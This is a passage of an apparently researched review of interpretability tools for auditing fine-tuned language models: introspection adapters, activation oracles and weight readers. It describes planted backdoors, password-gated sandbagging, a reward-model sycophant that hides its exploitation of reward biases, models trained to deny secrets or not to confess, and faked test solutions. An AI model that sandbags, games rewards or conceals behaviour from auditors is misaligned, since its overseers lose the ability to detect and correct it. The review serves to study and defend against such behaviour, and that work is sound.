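| Benign roleplay | 100 | A helpful character, such as a cautious medical expert |
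| Obscured malign | 56 | A harmful behaviour, usually alongside harmless distractions |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Wrong answers in one subject unless the prompt contains a password |

The researchers tried to remove easy clues from the training data. For example, they rewrote answers that stated a rule outright and gave the backdoored models examples of wrong triggers followed by normal answers.

The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Shenoy and colleagues kept 10% of the planted behaviours out of the first stage, collected the adapter's descriptions of those models, and had a language model grade them from 1 to 10. The better description in each pair had to score at least 7 and beat the other by at least 2 points. Some pairs used the true description, or a description of an unrelated behaviour. If y⁺ is the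 better description, y⁻ the worse one, p₀ the probability before this stage and p the probability now, DPO minimises

−log σ(β · [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The loss falls when the good description gains probability relative to the bad one. The first stage only raises the probability of true descriptions, while this stage also pushes down plausible false ones. In a comparison on the same seven categories, it improved results on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of models, with a larger gain on AuditBench than on most familiar categories.

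### Tests on models from other projects

The 14 concerning behaviours in AuditBench include excessive flattery and secret loyalty to a country. AuditBench plants each one in four ways, pairing one of two sources of training data (example conversations or synthetic documents about the behaviour) with one of two methods of training the model not to confess. The investigating agent can talk to a model and use one extra tool before it submits its ten guesses.

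The agent succeeded in 59% of runs with an introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The best tool that uses a model's internals reached 44%, and Shenoy and colleagues identify it as an activation oracle. The lead over the next-best tool corresponds to about three of the 56 models, and since these share only 14 behaviours, a different choice of behaviours could change it noticeably. The 15-point lead over the activation oracle is less likely to depend on that choice. Introspection adapters may no longer be the best tool, since *LoRAcles* (2026) reports the best results so far on AuditBench. It describes language models that take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them. These models were trained on adapters that had learned small sets of ordinary documents, so the method doesn't require planted behaviours for training.

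Without the agent, the introspection adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. Under the fairly loose grading instructions, "I sandbag on math problems" would count as correct for a model that sandbags only on number theory, because both belong to the same category of concern.

A harder test used nine models that answer harmful requests if the user writes them in a cipher. None of the models used to train the adapter had involved ciphers or learned to stop refusing harmful requests. Another language model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. Seven of the nine models were identified at least once. The correct guesses mentioned the missing refusals but never the cipher, whose name had appeared only in the users' messages during fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues similarly failed to recover triggers,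 even though their adapter, unlike this one, had been trained on that task.

The reward-model sycophant is a language model that learned to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it does so. It has 52 habits related to this purpose. Over 100 general questions, it reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without. One of the 16 was a habit that the sycophant had generalized to without direct training. This is a good result for an adapter trained on models that each had one behaviour to report. But the sycophant never reported that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model, so an auditor would have had to infer that purpose from the habits.

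Two further models sandbag, which means they deliberately perform below their ability. They come from an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute in which ten detection methods failed to identify such models reliably. Shenoy and colleagues tested them with an adapter whose training included the sandbagging category. Of its answers about these two models, 33.0% included a claim of some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. A single such claim therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model sandbags, which would raise a prior probability of 1% to about 2%.

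The adapter got the details mostly wrong, typically describing a model that, like the training models, fails questions on some subject unless the user gives a password. Shenoy and colleagues also point out that the two sandbagging models may share an irrelevant feature with the training models, such as a style of answering, and they had no harmless 70-billion-parameter models as a control. The raised rate is a reason to examine a model further, but weak evidence that the adapter detected the sandbagging itself.

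### Model size, variety and memorisation

Shenoy and colleagues consider the larger base model the most important of their three changes. To test the effect of size, they trained adapters on the same five categories of behaviour for three Qwen3 models. The share of answers that correctly described a held-out behaviour rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size, so size alone did not produce the gain. Because the test behaviours came from the same categories as the training behaviours, the experiment doesn't show how much size helps with new kinds of behaviour, the problem Goel and colleagues had left open.

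The experiment on variety did include unfamiliar models. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on one, three, five or seven categories.

| Test models | One category | Five categories | Seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out models from the training collection | 20.5% | – | 64.4% |
| AuditBench | 1.9% | 10.0% | No further gain |

Variety helped in both tests, but on AuditBench the gain was small in absolute terms and stopped after five categories. These figures are the percentage of single answers that were correct, so they cannot be compared with the agent's 59%.

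The choice of categories also matters. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried every combination of seven categories out of eight. On one group of misaligned AuditBench models, correct descriptions averaged 40.5% without benign roleplay and 25.6% with it. They suspect that a hundred examples of harmless behaviour teach the adapter not to expect harm. Yet the set of six categories that performed best overall includes benign roleplay and omits sandbagging and obscured malign behaviour. The seven-category adapter did better than the six-category one on some unfamiliar models and worse on others, so it is hard to tell from these results which categories to plant for a given audit.

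Adding more models of a familiar kind seems to help less. An adapter trained on 40% of the behaviours in each category did as well on AuditBench as one trained on all of them. A small collection still carries a risk that the adapter will memorise it. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained adapters on 520 of the Qwen3-14B models from Shenoy and colleagues. After 300 steps, when training had used each model about 18 times, the adapter had largely memorised the models, with a loss below 0.01. Its results on AuditBench then declined slightly.

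To remedy this, they create new training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones. If one model flatters users and another mentions tidal pools, the averaged model will usually do some of both, and its correct description combines the two. Averaging usually works for fine-tuned copies of one base model because their weights are still close together. When three quarters of the training examples were averaged models, the best rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench rose from about 15% to about 20%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points, or 31% in relative terms.

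The gain depended strongly on how AuditBench planted and concealed the behaviour. For models that learned from example conversations, the gain was 7.3 points under one method of training the models not to confess and 5.1 under the other. For the hardest combination, which used synthetic documents, it was only 0.36 points, and there the ordinary adapter had hardly improved on asking the model directly. Averaging recombines behaviours already planted, so it can't supply a kind that the collection lacks.

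### False reports and behaviours in the base model

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapters often report behaviours a model doesn't have. The false reports tend to describe behaviours from the training collection, and the problem is worst when the adapter is attached to the base model. The false reports may occur because the training data contained no case in which the right answer was that fine-tuning had changed nothing of interest.

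The main scores hardly penalise such errors. The rate of correct descriptions counts successes on models that have a behaviour, and an AuditBench agent can submit nine wrong guesses without penalty. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model has a hidden behaviour also needs the false-alarm rate on ordinary models, but Shenoy and colleagues give this rate only for sandbagging claims. In a separate experiment, they trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions as well, including whether a model had a particular behaviour. It answered those with over 90% accuracy, which suggests that an auditor could use follow-up questions to check a report. The adapter had trained on such questions, so the result doesn't show transfer to a new kind of question.

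An adapter could also learn to treat a behaviour as normal if the base model already had it, because every training copy would share it and no training answer would mention it. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench models. One gives Anthropic researchers uniformly positive feedback, and the other fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. When they added these behaviours after training the adapter, it described them in 22% and 26% of answers. When they used the AuditBench models as the base for all the training copies, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Without an adapter, neither model had admitted its behaviour when asked directly, so the adapter still had some ability to report it. But that ability is weaker for behaviours already in the base model, which include any that a developer's original training might have introduced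 by accident.

### Changes that nobody planted

Fine-tuning can have side effects, such as making a customer-service model trained on ordinary conversations more willing to help with harmful requests. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, from August 2026, tests whether adapters can report such changes. The researchers downloaded 213 public fine-tuning adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, made for many purposes. They gave each fine-tuned model and its base model 1,523 prompts in 13 safety categories, and a language model rated how far each response complied with a harmful request. The difference between the two models' average ratings in a category determined the correct answer, for example that the fine-tuned model had become slightly riskier on cyberattacks.

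This design separates new models from new questions, unlike most experiments with planted behaviours. One test used unseen models with familiar safety categories, another used familiar models with unseen categories, and the hardest used unseen models with unseen categories. No person or organisation on the repository had models in both the training and test sets, which reduces the risk of near-duplicates between them.

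The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over both base models. Each score combines accuracy with macro-F1, a measure that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations.

| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common training answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
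| Asking the model directly | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Redesigned adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

The standard adapter was clearly useful when only the model or only the category was new. When both were new, it was hardly better than always giving the most common answer. On the simplest question, whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither, the adapter was right 47.0% of the time for Qwen and 43.6% for Gemma, while the most common answer was right 48.4% and 51.0% of the time. Averaging separate tests of new models and new categories would not have revealed this failure.

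High scores on familiar models should also be treated with some caution. If fine-tuning made a model riskier in most of the training categories, it probably did so in the new ones as well, and a reader that recognises the model could use that pattern to answer. The researchers suspect that the probe benefits from such patterns.

Their redesigned adapter addresses a weakness of the usual method. At each layer, a standard adapter adds its own correction to the layer's output, without separate access to what fine-tuning contributed. The redesigned one receives the base model's output h and the fine-tuning change Δh as two inputs:

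new output = h + B · [A₁ · norm(h); A₂ · norm(Δh)].

Here A₁, A₂ and B are learned matrices, norm rescales a vector, and the semicolon joins two vectors end to end. In the hardest test, this design identified the direction of change correctly in 56.3% of cases for Qwen and 51.9% for Gemma, so it clearly beat always giving the same answer only for Qwen. When the researchers gave both branches the sum h + Δh, a stricter five-way score for Qwen fell from 32.5 to 17.5. Separate access to the change seems to matter, but the test set contained only about 10% of the 213 models.

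A probe takes less compute and did about as well as the adapters at choosing a label, but the adapters can also write a report of what changed. Both adapter designs wrote better reports than the model did when asked directly in all three tests, though they scored lower when the safety categories were new than when only the models were new.

### Recovering a whole document

A short label or sentence conveys little of what a complicated adapter does. In *From LoRA to Language*, Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover entire skill documents from LoRA adapters. A skill document gives instructions for a class of tasks, such as reviewing code, in a few hundred to a few thousand words. Developers increasingly convert these documents into adapters to save space in the prompt. The team's main method attaches such an adapter to its base model and trains a second adapter, the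 writer, to make the combined model write out the document. The loss has the same form as the one for introspection adapters, except that the right answer is a document.

On 37 held-out skills, two versions of the writer recovered 39% and 44% of the key instructions. With another skill's adapter attached, they recovered 1.3% to 1.5%, so the text must have come from the adapter. The control is needed because generic advice can also score points. In the same experiments, a reader that received the adapter's weights as data recovered 22.7% with the right adapter and 22.5% with a wrong one, because it had learned what skill documents usually contain and was not using the weights.

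The writers did best on adapters that had been trained to recite their documents, recovering 90% to 93% of the instructions in a set of 41 outside skills when the adapters had rank 64. But adapters are usually meant to change behaviour. When Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues trained adapters only to give the answers that a model with the document would give, the same writers recovered between 1% and 2%. These adapters had learned a good deal, since attaching one gave the base model about half of the document's benefit on test tasks. A writer trained on 45 adapters of this kind recovered only about 7%, and it memorised its training set.

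This seems to contradict the results on AuditBench, where models also learned behaviour without reciting a description of it, but the tasks differ in difficulty. An introspection adapter produces one sentence about the most prominent behaviour, and it trains on hundreds of models that learned by demonstration. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues asked for dozens of specific instructions, mostly using writers trained on a different kind of adapter. The 1% to 2% result shows how badly such a writer can transfer when fine-tuning stores the same content differently.

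The team also let an ordinary language model agent, not trained as a reader, run the base model and the adapted model side by side. For adapters that follow an arbitrary hidden rule in a household game, the agent stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions. For an adapter that just plays the game well, the agent wrote useful instructions, but an agent that practised the game without an adapter wrote equally useful ones. A correct description is therefore good evidence of reading only if the behaviour is hard to guess.

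### Why planted behaviours may be easier to read

Each adapter in these experiments was tested only on models fine-tuned from its own base model. Shenoy and colleagues used AuditBench, the cipher models and the sycophant to test the adapter on new behaviours and new fine-tuning methods, but not on a new base model. A new base model requires a new collection of fine-tuned copies and a new adapter. Boëlle and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because developers release base models rarely and fine-tune them often. They also expect larger changes in the fine-tuning procedure, such as a switch to reinforcement learning, to remain difficult.

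Planted behaviours may not resemble the ones auditors are looking for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, converting the average difference into words produced terms like "culinary" for the baking model, and adding it to the model's activations made the model write text similar to its fine-tuning data.

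A language model agent with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only talk to the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking on every input.

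Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow data also removed most of the trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves. One unrelated example for every ten narrow ones clearly weakened the trace, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer identified the subject of the fine-tuning reliably. Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially one small Llama model, which may explain part of the weakening.

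Shenoy and colleagues knew of this finding and mixed ordinary conversations into several of their training categories. That makes it harder for an adapter to learn from the traces, but it doesn't remove them from the test models. AuditBench plants some of its behaviours with synthetic documents, which were also used to train 20 of the 33 models that Minder and colleagues examined. If a constant trace helps an introspection adapter, its scores on planted behaviours will overstate how well it does on behaviours that emerge from broad training on mixed data. The August 2026 study used public adapters, which are less artificial. On those, the standard method did no better than always giving the same answer when both the model and the safety category were new.

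## Tests of activation readers on new questions

Researchers trained most of the adapters in the previous section to answer one fixed question about a model. An activation reader accepts any question in ordinary words, so researchers can test it on new questions about the model it was trained to read or about a new model. Karvonen and colleagues ran the most extensive early tests. Their readers worked to some degree on every new task, with success rates from about 14% to 97%.

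### Reading activations without training

The first methods of this kind involved no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes a vector from one run of a language model and inserts it into a second run on a different prompt, designed to reveal what the vector contains. In one example, the first run records the vector at the word "CEO". The second prompt shows a pattern of repeated words, such as "cat cat, hello hello", and ends with a placeholder. Once the vector from "CEO" replaces the placeholder's activation, the model should continue the pattern by writing the word that the vector represents.

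*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses a similar technique to answer questions about a vector. Language models can answer questions about a passage of text, so the second prompt asks about a passage, with the vector in the passage's place. Chen et al. applied this to cases such as ethical decisions and the recall of harmful knowledge.

Both methods rely on the model interpreting a vector inserted where it would never normally receive one. An early layer normally receives only the output of earlier layers, and a vector from the middle of the network can be quite different. Barez and colleagues describe LatentQA as a remedy for this mismatch, because it trains the second model on inserted vectors until they are no longer unusual inputs. They also list the generality of what the model learns as an open problem for LatentQA.

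### Training on questions about instructions

The pirate example from the first section is typical of Pan and colleagues' training data. If the reader received the activations from the instruction itself, it could answer by identifying the words "imagine you are a pirate". To prevent this shortcut, they withhold these activations for some of the training data and supply only those from the later text, such as the question about the colour of the sky. Attention has carried information from the instruction into those later tokens, so the reader has to learn how an instruction changes the processing of other text.

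Pan and colleagues compared their reader with SelfIE and Patchscopes on extracting facts from activations and on uncovering a persona that a hidden instruction had given the target model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the trained reader did better than both earlier methods. But the persona test is close to the training data, since the reader had trained on the same kind of question with different answers.

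### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues kept the LatentQA data and added two other training tasks, hoping that more varied training would let the reader answer questions of any kind. Their activation oracle is a LoRA adapter of rank 64 on a copy of the target model, so one model in memory can serve as both target and reader. With the adapter off, it processes a text and produces activations. With the adapter on, it answers questions about them. Training took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU for a model with 8 billion parameters.

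Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the target on a text and record the residual stream at one or more tokens, at 25%, 50% or 75% of the model's depth.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the number of the layer, one placeholder token for each recorded vector, and a question.
3. Run the oracle on this prompt and, after its second layer, add each recorded vector to the activation at its placeholder.
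4. Adjust the adapter to make the right answer more probable.

The third step uses the formula from the first section, h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖. Suppose the oracle's activation h is (3, 4), with length 5, and the recorded vector v is (0, 100), with length 100. The formula shrinks v to (0, 5) before adding it, which gives (3, 9). Plain addition would give (3, 104), and the oracle's own activation would hardly matter. LatentQA replaces h with v instead of adding the two. When the team tried replacement after the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold in training on all three families of open models, so it switched to the formula.

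| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Describe how the target will behave, using data from Pan and colleagues |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no about a text, for instance whether it is a negative review or mentions London |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the 1 to 50 tokens that come before or after the recorded ones |

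The seven classification datasets already had labels, and context prediction doesn't need them because the right answer comes from the text itself. The team also varied how many vectors the oracle received and where in the text they came from. Oracles that had always received a vector from the same position generalized poorly.

The secret-word test shows how the finished oracle works. The target is a copy of Gemma-2-9B-IT fine-tuned to give hints about one word, such as "gold", without ever stating it. The researchers send it the message "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and record a single vector at the token that opens the target's reply, before it has written anything. They insert this vector into the oracle's prompt and ask, "What is the secret word in this text?" The message doesn't contain the word, so the oracle can't find it by reconstructing what the user wrote,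 and it can only guess unless it detects information about the word in the vector.

In all of the team's tests, the target was the oracle's own base model or a fine-tuned copy of it. The training activations came only from the base model, so a fine-tuned copy was a new target, but only on the second rung of the target scale. The oracle depends on directions in the activations keeping roughly the same meaning after fine-tuning, which they usually do because fine-tuning changes the model so little. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a later study, trains oracles on activations from fine-tuned copies.

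### Held-out classification

One test keeps the target fixed and changes only the question. Karvonen and colleagues gave oracles yes-or-no questions from seven datasets that were not used in training, including whether a sentence is in a given language, whether its subject is singular, and whether a headline is about China. The oracles received one vector from near the end of each text. They did clearly better than untrained models, which scored close to guessing.

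The held-out questions are of a kind seen in training but on new topics, and some of those topics are close to the training ones. The question in one held-out dataset is whether a historical figure is male, and in one training dataset it is whether a text is about a male person. Deciding whether a headline is about China is also similar to deciding whether a text mentions London.

The team also varied the layer that supplied the vectors. Accuracy stayed high at 33% and 66% of the model's depth, although the oracle had trained only on three other depths. It dropped sharply at 0% and 10%. Those layers were further from the ones used in training and probably also contain less of the relevant information, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

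### Models that keep a secret

Three harder tests use models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). Each model uses a piece of knowledge but denies having it. One kind gives hints about a secret word. Another follows an extra instruction written into its prompt in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters and digits. The third gives advice suited to a male or a female user but claims not to know the user's gender.

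Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that make secrets artificially easy to read, as the previous section described. Cywiński and colleagues therefore added ten unrelated conversations for every training example that involved the secret word or the gender. In an earlier draft without these added conversations, methods that use the model's internals worked unrealistically well on the secret word.

The researchers call such methods white-box, and they call methods that only send prompts and collect responses black-box. One white-box method, the logit lens, converts an activation from the middle of the model directly into likely next words. Another, the sparse autoencoder, splits an activation into many features that people can often interpret. The strongest black-box methods write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", or the beginning of the user's next message, and let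 the model continue.

| Secret | Activation oracle | Best white-box baseline | Best black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 21% | 4% | Below the oracle |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% | Over 90% |
| User's gender | 97% | Below the oracle | Over 90%, but below the oracle |

The oracle beat the white-box baselines on all three tasks. But an auditor who can write the start of a model's reply doesn't need the oracle for the encoded instruction, and gains only a few points from it on gender, where guessing would be right half the time. The oracle helps most with the secret word, although a stronger black-box method may exist for that task. Cywiński and colleagues found that fine-tuning had mainly suppressed the word in English, and their success rate improved notably when they asked for it in another language.

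The comparison with the baselines is also imperfect. Karvonen and colleagues took the baseline scores from the earlier paper, in which a small language model (4 or 8 billion parameters) guessed the secret from each method's output. The oracle is a copy of the target, with 9 or 70 billion parameters, and it answers directly. Part of its lead could therefore come from using a more capable model to interpret the evidence. On the encoded instruction, however, the small model had an advantage because it made five guesses and only the best one counted.

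The questions also differ in how new they were to the oracle. It had been trained to judge whether a text is about a man, so the gender question was new mainly because the answer came from fine-tuning rather than from the text. Asking what a hidden instruction says resembles the LatentQA data. The oracle scored lowest when asked for a secret word, which is the furthest from its training questions, but an open-ended answer is also harder than a choice between two. The word may also often be absent from the activations because, as Cywiński and colleagues point out, a model can refuse to answer without recalling its secret.

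### Naming what fine-tuning changed

The fourth test used a kind of input that was absent from the oracle's training. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT on risky financial advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, or bad medical advice, producing six models. Half of each training set was ordinary conversation. They then gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They subtracted the original model's activations on the first ten tokens from the fine-tuned model's and gave the oracle the differences.

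Subtraction removes much of what the two models have in common, including the joke, and leaves what fine-tuning changed. The oracle had been trained only on ordinary activations. The team asked it, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" and did not try other wordings. They then gave ten of its answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. In some runs, the agent could also prompt both models.

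With the oracle, the agent averaged about 2 on the scale of 1 to 5, where 2 means roughly identifying the subject. It scored the same with Activation Difference Lens, the method Minder and colleagues used to find traces of narrow fine-tuning, and slightly lower when it could only talk to the models. The oracle was easier to apply because the older method needs about 100 trial outputs to adjust one of its settings for each task.

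The tie at 2 is hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues consider it close to the maximum, because higher marks require recognising that the fine-tuning was unsafe, and five of the six models behaved normally on unrelated questions. The sixth, Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on financial advice, gave misaligned answers to 18% of those questions. But all six models still misbehaved on the narrow subject of their fine-tuning, and the grading scale awards 3 points for naming the subject and hinting that something is wrong with it. A better reader could arguably have scored 3. If so, both methods missed the part of the change that an auditor would care about most.

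The version of the paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026 keeps the original summary of the four tests, in which the oracles match or exceed the white-box baselines on all four and the best baseline of any kind on three. Karvonen and colleagues give lay readers the example of asking an oracle about a secretly manipulative model, "What is this model's hidden goal?" None of the four tests includes that question. The closest is the test on bad advice, where identifying the subject was enough to get the typical score.

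### Facts about invented people

Another test measures whether readers can recover facts that exist only in the target's weights. The researchers invented 100 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They shuffled these attributes at random so that a person's name gave no clue to the rest. Someone called Ahmed Hassan, for example, might come from Italy and like jollof rice. They then fine-tuned models on 500 short biographies and interviews for each person.

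The target processes only the words "My name is Ahmed Hassan", and the oracle has to answer a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?" The oracle can't find the answer through text inversion, because the text doesn't contain it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier LatentQA readers scored within the margin of error of chance on a test of this design.

Without training, the three open models answered about 5% of these questions correctly. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an attribute, so naming one common food every time would score about the same. Fully trained oracles reached about 14%, and an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

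Most answers were still wrong, but 100% accuracy may not be attainable. On a similar dataset, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations were right only 25% of the time. The targets' own accuracy also depended on the question format. They answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", where guessing gives 50%. The oracles for Qwen and Llama did better than their targets on the yes-or-no questions. An oracle can thus sometimes extract a fact that the target fails to use in its own answer. This is useful to an auditor, but it also means that an oracle's correct answer doesn't prove the target would act on the fact.

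The gap between 14% and 35% is not evidence that oracles work better on more capable models, because the Claude oracle differed in several other ways. The researchers trained all of its weights instead of a LoRA adapter, replaced activations instead of adding to them, and used vectors from one layer instead of three. Claude may also have stored the facts differently.

### Variety and quantity of training data

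Karvonen and colleagues attribute the oracles' performance largely to broad training. To test this, they compared an untrained model with three oracles: one trained only on instructions, one on instructions and classification, and one on all three tasks. They ran the comparison on twelve pairs of model and test, covering held-out classification and invented people on four models, plus the secret-keeping tasks. The oracle trained on all three tasks scored highest in ten pairs and was within the margin of error of the best score in the other two.

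The pattern is consistent, but each addition also enlarged the training set, from 64,000 examples to 400,000 and then to 1 million. A second experiment, on Qwen3-8B only, separates the two factors.

| Training data | Total examples | Context prediction | Labelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and classification | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| All three tasks | 400,000 | 240,000 | 160,000 |
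| All three tasks | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 |

The oracle in the second row beat the one in the first on most measures, although it had seen less than half as many labelled questions. Both trained on the same total amount of data, so quantity can't explain the difference. The third oracle trained on the same tasks as the second and did best overall, so more data must have helped too.

With three datasets, however, adding variety means adding one particular task. Context prediction may be better training than classification, whatever it is mixed with. An oracle trained on 400,000 context-prediction examples alone would have tested this. The full mixture did beat oracles trained on single tasks in the secret-keeping tests, but it contains more examples than any of the single-task datasets. To show that variety itself helps, researchers would need to train oracles on several different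 selections from many tasks, keeping the total number of examples fixed.

Qwen3-8B was also a favourable choice of model because its instruction-only oracle did poorly on the invented people and the secret word, leaving much to gain from other data. On Gemma and Llama, instruction-only oracles were already about as good as the best white-box baselines on the three secrets. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the value of added variety depends on the model and the task.

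Claude Haiku 3.5 shows this dependence most clearly. On open questions about the invented people, its oracles scored the same, within the margin of error, with every training mixture. On the yes-or-no version, broader training clearly beat instruction-only training for all four models, including Claude. That gain may come partly from practice with the format, since the classification data consist entirely of yes-or-no questions.

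On the secret-word task with Gemma, the instruction-only oracle's accuracy depended heavily on which activations it received at test time. It named the word in 4.4% of cases when given the activations from the whole prompt, and in 21.6% when given only the vector from the token that opens the reply. The higher figure is about the same as the 21% reported for training on the full mixture, so much of the oracle's lead over the white-box baselines on this task doesn't require broad training.

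Training on the full mixture also makes an oracle's accuracy less sensitive to the learning rate. On the gender task, an instruction-only oracle scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. Oracles trained on the full mixture scored about the same at every learning rate except the highest. An auditor who doesn't know the right answers can't tell which of several oracles to trust, so this stability may matter more in practice than a few points of peak accuracy.

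In their summary, published by Anthropic, the researchers suggest that further scaling could bring predictable improvements, but two sizes of the full mixture on one model are weak evidence for a prediction. Later recipes change more than the amount of data. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes better training conversations, text that the target wrote, activations from several layers at once and a stronger injection. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of the target.

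### Wrong answers and missing confidence

Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and usually answer even when they have little basis for it, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. When asked for the secret word, the oracles were wrong nearly four times out of five, and their wrong answers looked no different from correct ones.

Users can measure how strongly an oracle prefers an answer by comparing the probabilities it assigns to each option. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with an oracle trained by the original recipe. The researchers ask whether the target believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and compare how strongly the oracle favours each word. They then repeat the question with the options reversed, because the oracle may prefer whichever comes last. To learn how often a strong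 preference is correct, users need cases with known answers.

The scores also depended partly on known answers, because the team used validation data to choose its prompts for the secret-keeping tasks. Reading activations from one token worked best for the secret word, while reading them from the whole prompt worked best for the other two secrets. Activations from halfway through the model worked better than those from three quarters of the way through. An auditor facing an unknown secret has no validation data to guide these choices. Karvonen and colleagues recommend the whole prompt as the default in that situation, although it worked less well than one token for the secret word.

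Simpler methods may be enough for some everyday uses. In one informal trial, Qwen3-8B gave fourteen details about the film *Her*, three of them false. An oracle flagged three of the details as doubtful, two of which were false. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions worked about as well. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* judges released oracles to be poor general-purpose safety tools but considers their limitations fixable.

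Anthropic's summary raises a further concern, which applies even to correct answers. A target's activations may encode several clues about a user without encoding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess demographics could infer "Irish" from those clues. The answer would be true of the user, but it would reflect the oracle's inference rather than the target's.

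## Control experiments: does the answer come from the activations?

An activation reader can answer correctly without getting the answer from the target's activations. Suppose a target has just processed the words "Marie Curie was born in". A reader receives the activations and is asked which country this person comes from, and it answers "Poland". The activations may already contain the target's next word, and the reader may have decoded it. But the reader is a language model with much the same knowledge as the target, so it may instead have rebuilt Curie's name from the activations and supplied the country itself, which is called text inversion. If the question mentions Curie by name, the reader can answer without using the activations.

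An answer inferred from the input text alone tells an auditor nothing about the target, since the auditor already has the text and could put the question to any language model. Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles mostly on examples that ask for nearby text, so the training rewards text inversion (recovering text from activations).

### Keeping the text fixed and changing the target

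Researchers can separate these cases with a control. In the example, they could fine-tune a copy of the target on documents stating that Curie was born in Sweden, run the original and the copy on the same five words, and ask the reader the same question each time. They could also ask the question without inserting any activations.

| How the reader finds its answer | Original target | Altered copy | No activations |
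|---|---|---|---|
| Detects what the target represents | Poland | Sweden | No basis for an answer |
| Rebuilds the text and adds its own knowledge | Poland | Poland | No basis for an answer |
| Uses its own knowledge and the name in the question | Poland | Poland | Poland |

The test in which Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues attached the wrong skill's adapter applied this logic to a weight reader, whose score hardly changed.

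Altered copies take work to make, so researchers often change the earlier text instead and record activations only from later words that stay the same. This control is weaker because attention carries information from earlier words into later ones. If the answer changes, the reader must be using the activations, but it may be reconstructing the earlier text from them. An unchanged answer is evidence against the reader only if the target's activations contained the relevant difference.

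A text-only baseline is even easier to run. A language model answers the question from the target's input, without the activations. If it does as well as the reader, the test gives no evidence that the reader extracts anything beyond the text. The reader might still do so, but it would take a harder test to establish that.

### Standard tests that need only the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this baseline on a standard test of activation readers. They call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from prompting it. The test has six kinds of question, such as which currency a country uses, which sport an athlete plays and which constellation a star belongs to. For each question, the target processes a text about the subject, and the reader must supply the missing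 fact. The table shows average accuracy over the six kinds.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA reader, with activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, with activations | 38% | 27% |
| The same language model, with the text only | 64% | 68% |

In each column, the target, reader and baseline are versions of the same language model and share its knowledge. On average, the readers did not beat the baseline, as they should have if the activations supplied anything beyond that knowledge.

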